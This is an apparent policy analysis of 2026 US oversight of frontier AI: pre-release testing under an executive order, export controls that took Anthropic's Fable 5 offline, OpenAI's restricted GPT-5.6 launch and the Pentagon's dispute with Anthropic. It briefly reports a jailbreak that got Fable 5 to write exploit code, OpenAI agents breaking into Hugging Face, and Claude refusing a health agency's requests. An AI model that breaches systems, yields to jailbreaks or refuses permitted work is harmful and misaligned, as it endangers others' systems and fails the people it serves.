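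Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section may be read to authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This rules out one legal argument for licensing but doesn't prohibit it. Congress could still require licensing, a later president could replace the order, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the administration used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's most capable models.

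Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Heron, could therefore give the NSA its model on June 1 and share it with a hospital network on July 1, even if the NSA found the model's hacking abilities alarming. It could also ignore the process. This makes the order weaker than a notification rule. The Mondaq article predicts more pressure in practice, because a developer that refuses to take part risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Outsiders would find that pressure hard to measure, especially since neither the companies nor the government must disclose who took part.

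### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, and officials briefed companies on it the next day. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. Axios (2026) reported in a September *Scoop* that companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final document and were partly relying on memory.

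Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people at the briefings. An August *Scoop* from Axios (2026) cites them as saying that a covered model must be closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk, but that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release and was never meant for Chinese developers. Officials also left out any procedure for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

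Keeping the tests secret is partly justified, since a developer could train a model to do well on published questions, and the questions might help attackers. Secrecy is harder to justify for the definition of a covered model or the rules on who reviews it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, as saying that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He may be right about the danger, but because the voluntary process is secret, outsiders can't tell whether developers actually wait for consent.

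On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework or indicated when it might. Sam Altman had said the previous week that OpenAI submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and he called the process "productive". His account does not indicate whether an unfavourable review would have delayed Astra.

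### The evidence on biology

The best public experiment on biological uplift, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), appeared in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who judged their work did not know which group each sample came from.

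Access to AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

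The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no uplift. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, and so few people did that the comparison lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the chance of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have missed the effect almost two times out of three. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 640 people, more than four times as many as took part.

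The trial could also have understated or overstated the danger in other ways. Most participants were students with four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker might become much better at it. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and most of the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory work involves physical skills that are easier to learn by watching. The models date from mid-2025, and no similar laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models seems to have appeared.

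Developers assess their own models under written safety policies. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

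OpenAI's cyber findings in 2026 were more definite. In February, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cyber risk. On September 1, *Path to Astra* put GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the highest level. OpenAI's 2025 policy reserves that level for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company set the threshold itself, judged that its model had crossed it and responded with safeguards and restricted access rather than a ban.

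### Why cyber evidence moved the White House further

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for better screening of customers who order synthetic DNA and for CAISI to evaluate models for biological risks. But the plan put no condition on releasing a model, and the June order does not mention biology. Several explanations are plausible, and a single comparison can't fully distinguish between them.

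One possible explanation is that cyber demonstrations are easier to see and check. A maintainer can reproduce a reported flaw and fix it, and anyone can later inspect the repair. A convincing demonstration of biological uplift would require someone to make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers use harmless substitutes and argue about how much the results prove. The timing fits this explanation. Developers warned about biology in 2025 without a demonstration, while the cyber tests revealed flaws in software that the government itself uses.

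Anthropic's decision to withhold the model probably helped too. In 2025, Sacks had dismissed the company's safety advocacy as "fearmongering" to gain favourable regulation, according to Jones Walker's article. That charge is harder to make against a company that gives up sales, although a restricted release also brings publicity. The British tests made it less likely that Anthropic was exaggerating. With biology, developers added safeguards and released their models, so officials had no withheld product to ask about.

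The order's text best supports another explanation, that powerful agencies had a direct stake in cyber capabilities. It gives leading roles to the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and names no health agency. According to a second-hand account by Habtoor Research, Vice President Vance warned technology executives that models with these capabilities could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants. Thirty days of early access to a new model also lets these agencies find and patch flaws before attackers can exploit them. A health agency would gain much less from that month, because vaccines against a new pathogen usually take much longer to develop and distribute.

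Disputed measurement seems to explain less of why officials acted on cyber but not on biology. The trial by Hong and colleagues gave sceptics a reason to doubt biological uplift, but the cyber evidence also had serious gaps, including undefended targets and no trial with human attackers, and officials acted on cyber anyway. If uncertainty alone had held them back on biology, it should have made them more cautious about cyber too. It might still have mattered in combination with the lack of an agency that wanted to act.

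If agencies responded because they wanted to use the models for defence, stronger cyber evidence may lead them to demand early access rather than a veto. That would be awkward for supporters of licensing, since an agency that wants a model quickly has little reason to make it wait for approval. Better biological evidence could make a stronger case for a veto, because early access does less to reduce biological harm, but researchers find this evidence the hardest to produce.

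### What clear uplift would have to mean

Uplift should be measured against the best model an attacker could otherwise obtain, including open models from China, because beating an internet search is a low standard once capable models are available. If Heron helps a criminal little more than Moonshot's Kimi K3 does, keeping Heron off the market prevents little harm. A test also has to specify the attacker, because a model may greatly improve a beginner's chances and hardly help a government laboratory, or the reverse. Tests of cyberattacks should include working defences. Every test should use the model as customers would receive it and estimate how easily they could get around its safeguards.

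Even clear uplift wouldn't by itself justify prior approval. A stop order could deal with a closed model that remains on its developer's computers, provided officials notice the danger and act before it does much damage. The case for prior approval is stronger when harm would be fast or when nobody can withdraw the model, so it is strongest for open models. Yet the August framework reportedly excludes open models, because officials built it around cooperation with companies that keep their models closed.

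The standard of proof may matter even more. Suppose a law forbids models that at least double a beginner's chance of success at dangerous laboratory work, and Larkfield's trial of Heron gives the same pooled estimate as the trial by Hong and colleagues, 1.4 with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That result neither proves nor rules out a doubling, so Heron can be sold if the government must prove one, but cannot be sold if Larkfield must rule one out. A larger trial would narrow the range, but even the small trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory, almost twice as long as the June order's window, and its results appeared six months later.

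Officials would therefore have to rely on quicker tests, and experts disagree about how informative those are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when tests involve several AI agents working together instead of a single model. A licensing law could address this by requiring less than proof to justify caution, such as credible evidence from two independent teams. Developers would object, sometimes correctly, that false alarms could then block harmless models.

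Nobody is yet well placed to certify the result. The NSA has the cyber expertise and can protect secret tests, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has an interest in both having powerful hacking tools and restricting them. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it would first need legal authority, more staff and a published standard.

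Private evaluators could do some of the testing. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* quotes Trahan's proposal that the government accredit organisations to work inside AI companies and call in officials when the companies fall short. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and each promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single method of testing. NPR found that evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator may hesitate to call a model dangerous if it needs the developer's permission to test the next one.

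The gap is wider for biology. The June order makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding on cyber capability, but no official has to decide when a model gives too much help with a pathogen. Congress could assign that job to CAISI and have it draw on biologists from the health agencies and national laboratories. Until someone assigns it, the main test remains the developers' own thresholds, which each company can revise.

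## Release restrictions imposed on national security grounds in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration twice limited access to frontier models. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, and Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at officials' request. Critics on the left and the right called the result licensing, but the White House denied that it was.

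### How an export rule took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Project Glasswing partners could use it.

On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This type of letter notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes (2026).

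An export rule can stop a domestic release because of a doctrine called the deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, receives the same letter about its model Heron, and a Brazilian student in Texas asks Heron to check some code. On Commerce's theory, Larkfield has exported Heron to Brazil. American citizens could lawfully keep using the model, but Larkfield has no quick way to identify them, so it can safely comply only by switching Heron off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) similarly explains that the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

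The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. For one of the flaws, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

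When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no capability beyond what was already available. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back. Officials may also have worried more about what someone else could do with the method than about what Amazon had found. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would reach Mythos this way, but it relies on anonymous sources for this.

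More broadly, the company objected that no developer could meet the standard. It suspected that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would halt every new release.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but officials could vet the organisations on the list, which they could not do for the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A letter of June 30 ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned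 the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to stay offline for 18 days.

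Besides repairing one product, Anthropic made promises about future models. It offered the government expanded access to models and their safeguards before broad release, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government.

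The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but its order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or code, so the developer has hardly "released" the technology to them. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had said in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce the power it claimed. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the controls ended a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Export law also exempts most of these decisions from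 ordinary judicial review. A general permit scheme would be easier to challenge, and Just Security predicts that courts would immediately frustrate one that lacked plausible statutory backing.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

No comparable order against OpenAI has become public. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and its launch plans to the government, and on June 26 announced a limited release "at their request". It described the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies. Waiting for officials to approve a list of users is much closer to licensing than sharing the list with them, which is a form of notification.

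The request changed OpenAI's plans. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had intended an open launch. He had told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" (Axios's phrase) for a broad launch. Neither OpenAI nor the White House seems to have published a document granting permission.

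### The argument that this was licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that a licensing system already exists in practice. He accepts that no single step created it, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He considers the framework officials completed in August voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. His main evidence is that OpenAI complied two weeks later.

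Conner worries most about abuse. He points out that because the rules are secret, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. He has no evidence that either has happened, but nothing officials have published would prevent them from doing so.

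People with quite different politics made similar criticisms. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, said on June 26 that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS, citing Politico.

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The June 2 order disclaims mandatory licensing, and no general rule requires developers to apply for a license. The known interventions were few and came before officials had written the framework that the order called for. OpenAI described the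 limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

The disclaimer is the weakest of these points, because it covers only one section of the order and the export controls rested on other laws. The small number of cases is a stronger objection. Conner's evidence about OpenAI is also a problem, because Axios reported that the company was already working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic. Fear of the same treatment therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have made the request harder to refuse.

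### Testing the label against the marks of a licence

An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a duty to apply, a deadline for officials to decide, written reasons for the decision and some way to appeal. The table compares the two June episodes and the August framework on these five features.

| Mark of a licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
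| Published criteria | No | No | No, the criteria are secret |
| Duty to apply | Yes, for Anthropic alone | No | No |
| Deadline for officials | 90 days for an ordinary export licence, none for lifting the controls | None known | Up to 30 days of early access |
| Written reasons | None in the June 12 letter | None published | Unknown |
| Appeal | Very limited court review | No order to appeal against | None known |

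Anthropic literally needed a licence for 18 days. The two letters that restored access removed that requirement, first for a list of organisations and then for everyone, rather than granting a licence. Four House members, two from each party, had asked on June 18 what criteria would restore access, on what timeline and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had judged other models by the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

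Most of the five marks protect the applicant, so a government that leaves them out has more control over developers than a normal licensing office would. Their absence therefore doesn't refute Conner, but it does show that the June system lacked most of what makes licensing predictable. A supporter of licensing could fairly say that the system was nothing like the proposal.

The Anthropic case is best described as a stop order that became a licence requirement. Officials recalled a model already on sale, and the company then had to satisfy them before the model could return to the market. The GPT-5.6 case has none of the five marks, but it fits the definition of de facto licensing better because OpenAI apparently waited for consent that no law required. A single instance does not establish a licensing regime, so whether Conner's label is accurate depends on what developers did next.

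### Whether the practice lasted

In mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future limited releases. Another source expected Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws, to let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The same story included a White House official's denial.

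Little is known about what has happened since then, mainly because the August framework is secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The review of GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether developers wait for consent, and no later export-control order against a frontier model seems to have become public.

The clearest later intervention was a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold back models from British testers. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle on September 25, reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners abroad. The request didn't block public release, but it matters because Britain's AI Security Institute had provided the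 main independent check on what Mythos Preview could do.

Four days later, public policy moved in the opposite direction. On September 29, six companies signed an accord at the White House that relies on what Trump called self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the White House announced involves asking permission to release a model.

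Officials also had to respond that week to American AI companies' disclosure of discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement on December 2, summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the NSA and two other agencies judged that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat and called for faster upgrades. The statement apparently restricted no model. In June a disputed jailbreak had been enough to take Fable 5 off the market, so the threshold for restricting a model may have risen, or officials may have trusted the companies more because they had assessed the problem together.

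Companies now impose some delays themselves. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Outsiders would struggle to tell a voluntary delay from one that officials had quietly encouraged.

A lasting approval system would also need a capable office to run it. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn, and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, América TeVé's longer version of the same Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.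 The office had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. In that condition, it could advise the president on a particular model but could hardly review every frontier release to a consistent standard.

Formal control therefore lasted 18 days. Informal control probably continued, at least over early access, but the public evidence doesn't show that developers generally waited for consent.

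### Whether informal control helps or hinders a statute

The June episodes gave both Congress and the developers a reason to want a law. Members of both parties sent the House letter within a week, and one signer, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By the end of June it wanted Congress to codify rules that applied equally to every frontier developer, the same kind of certainty that launch companies had wanted in 1984.

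Critics of the June restrictions mostly want a better stop order. Conner's article recommends a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. ARI, the advocacy group, asks for a clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a deployment, and for compulsory testing before release. In November Amodei asked for a power to halt development temporarily. Only ARI's testing requirement comes close to prior approval, and even that could work without a licence.

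Informal control also reduces the need for a law, as the Interior Department's existing powers probably did after Deepwater Horizon. A president who can take a model offline in one afternoon has little reason to sign a bill that would make him publish criteria and defend his decisions in court.

The episodes made licensing look worse to people who already disliked it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that restricting access to America's best models endangered the president's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Even Conner, who wants more oversight, uses "licensing" as an accusation.

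The events of June probably made a stop-order statute more likely but did little to advance prior approval. That could change if a court ruled that export law doesn't cover remote use of a model, because the president would then need new authority from Congress to repeat the June order. The Remote Access Security Act would have the opposite effect. It would give the Commerce Department firmer authority over foreigners' access to models, so legislators would have less reason to write a separate law for frontier AI.

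## Conditions set through defense procurement

The Pentagon can put conditions on an AI developer without a new law, by refusing to buy from a company that rejects them. In February 2026 it told Anthropic to drop its last limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defense work. A government buyer could also use this power to demand safer models, and procurement might then partly substitute for licensing.

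### How a purchasing rule could act like a licence

The buyer writes a standard into its contracts. A certifier checks suppliers against it, and those without a certificate lose that buyer's business. Within that market the rule is as strict as a licence, because an uncertified product is excluded until officials act. The rule affects other customers only if suppliers decide to meet the standard in everything they sell.

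Whether a developer makes a separate defense edition or delays every release for testing depends mostly on cost. Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary developer, makes $100 million a year in profit from selling its model Heron to the Pentagon, which now requires a month of testing before it accepts each new version. A separate defense edition would cost Larkfield $40 million a year. Delaying every release by a month, including the consumer one, would cost $300 million because rivals would get ahead. Larkfield would therefore make the defense edition and release Heron to everyone else without the month of testing.

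If the Pentagon instead wanted better protection for Heron's weights, Larkfield would protect them everywhere, because that costs $20 million and a separate secure system for the defense copy costs $30 million. If the cheapest way to comply cost more than $100 million, Larkfield would stop selling to the Pentagon. A purchasing rule is therefore more likely to spread beyond defense sales if it concerns a developer's security than if it delays releases, which is mainly how licensing works.

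### Cloud services, contractors and clearances

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. An independent assessor tests the service, an agency authorizes it, and other agencies can reuse the result. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for government customers, so their other customers don't necessarily get the same protections.

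The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defense contractors that hold non-public government information. Many can assess themselves, but those with more sensitive data generally need an outside assessor. A contractor can save money by keeping defense data in one part of its network, since only that part must meet CMMC requirements. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt.

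A facility security clearance comes closest to a licence for the developer itself. Officials vet the company, its owners and its senior managers before it can do classified work, and they may require it to limit the influence of foreign owners. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company before it can be vetted. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

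The figures in the table are approximate.

| Scheme | Reach | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Nearly all federal cloud purchases, but probably only a few percent of cloud spending worldwide | Traditionally a year or more, though the government's final review fell to weeks in 2025 |
| CMMC | About 221,000 companies by the Pentagon's 2024 estimate, roughly a third of which need an outside assessor | Often a year or more, most of it preparation |
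| Facility clearance | All classified contract work, done by around 10,000 companies | Several months to well over a year |

All three schemes protect the government's own data and systems, and none tests whether a product is safe for the public. They have had limited effect on what companies sell to other customers, because companies can often afford to make a separate version for the government. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025.

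The Pentagon runs something like model-by-model approval for its own systems. Each new Claude model goes through security tests and independent evaluations by the department and outside cloud companies before anyone may use it in operations. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The approval doesn't affect whether the public gets a model, but it shows that officials can examine one before they rely on it.

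### What the defense authorisation acts require

Congress passes a defense authorization act nearly every year. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls this an important first. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its purchasing regulations and into CMMC, making it binding on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. In setting the requirements, the Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

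Section 1512 is broader but mostly concerns the department itself. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists the section's main requirement as a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, which would have been mid-June 2026. A report on threats and security measures was due by August 31.

It is unclear how far the Pentagon has got in implementing either section. No contract clause based on section 1513 seems to have taken effect by early December 2026. It would be surprisingly quick if one had, since the Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 and the rule that put it into contracts took effect only in November 2025.

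Once in force, section 1513 would have most of the parts of a licence: a standard, a way to check compliance, and exclusion from the defense market for those who fail. It would not require anyone to show that a model is safe to release, but it could reduce one danger to the public, the theft of a powerful model. If Heron's defense edition has nearly the same weights as its consumer edition, protecting only the defense copy achieves little, so Larkfield would have a reason to protect both. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the section in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

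The fiscal 2027 act is unfinished. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Its sponsors evidently wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and learn from failures. Neither heading suggests control over commercial releases, though the final text may differ.

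According to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress still had to negotiate and pass that text in mid-November, and disputes over the size of the defense budget and possible military action against Iran made the outcome uncertain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the act together with defense spending. The two chambers don't seem to have agreed on a final version by early December. If they don't finish before the new Congress meets in January, the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again.

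### How the dispute with Anthropic began

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had passed the government's main security checks, obtaining its clearance and approval for Claude to be used in the most sensitive unclassified work. In July, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defense users already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks in which AI kills without human control. The Pentagon had not recorded these limits as a security risk.

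That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department wanted a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce its terms by technical means.

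On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply national defense needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

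Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply classified systems at almost the same time. In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to a rival that tried to negotiate. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to take the work.

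The Pentagon made the designation formal on March 3 under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each law has its own route for challenges. The older law, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that any person may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the system.

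In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching suppliers (Lin, 2026). On August 27 she ruled that both the section 3252 designation and the wider ban were unlawful. Congress had not authorised Hegseth to make every defense contractor cut ties with a company. He had also skipped required steps. Michael had written the risk assessment himself, although regulations assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence, and the record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

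Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access and switch off a model already on military systems. Other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. She thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

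The D.C. Circuit appeals court took a different view of the 2018 act. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had been fighting Iran since shortly after the dispute began. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one.

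The judges disagreed mainly over the word "manipulate". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a hostile motive under the 2018 act, but the dissenting judge did. The majority judges thought it was enough that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. They relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused some requests from a health agency. Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

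The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reported that the majority in Washington attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term rather than to its speech. The timing supports both explanations, because the company was publicly criticising the Pentagon's position while it negotiated. Hegseth's threat came with a deadline for accepting the term, which favours the majority's view. But he also attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" in his announcement on February 27, and the Pentagon counted the company's dealings with the press against it in the risk assessment.

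The Pentagon's practical concern was reasonable, since a commander needs to know that a tool will work. But it could have met that concern by choosing another supplier, and Lin accepted that it was free to do so. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, also noted that the department invoked a rarely used law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

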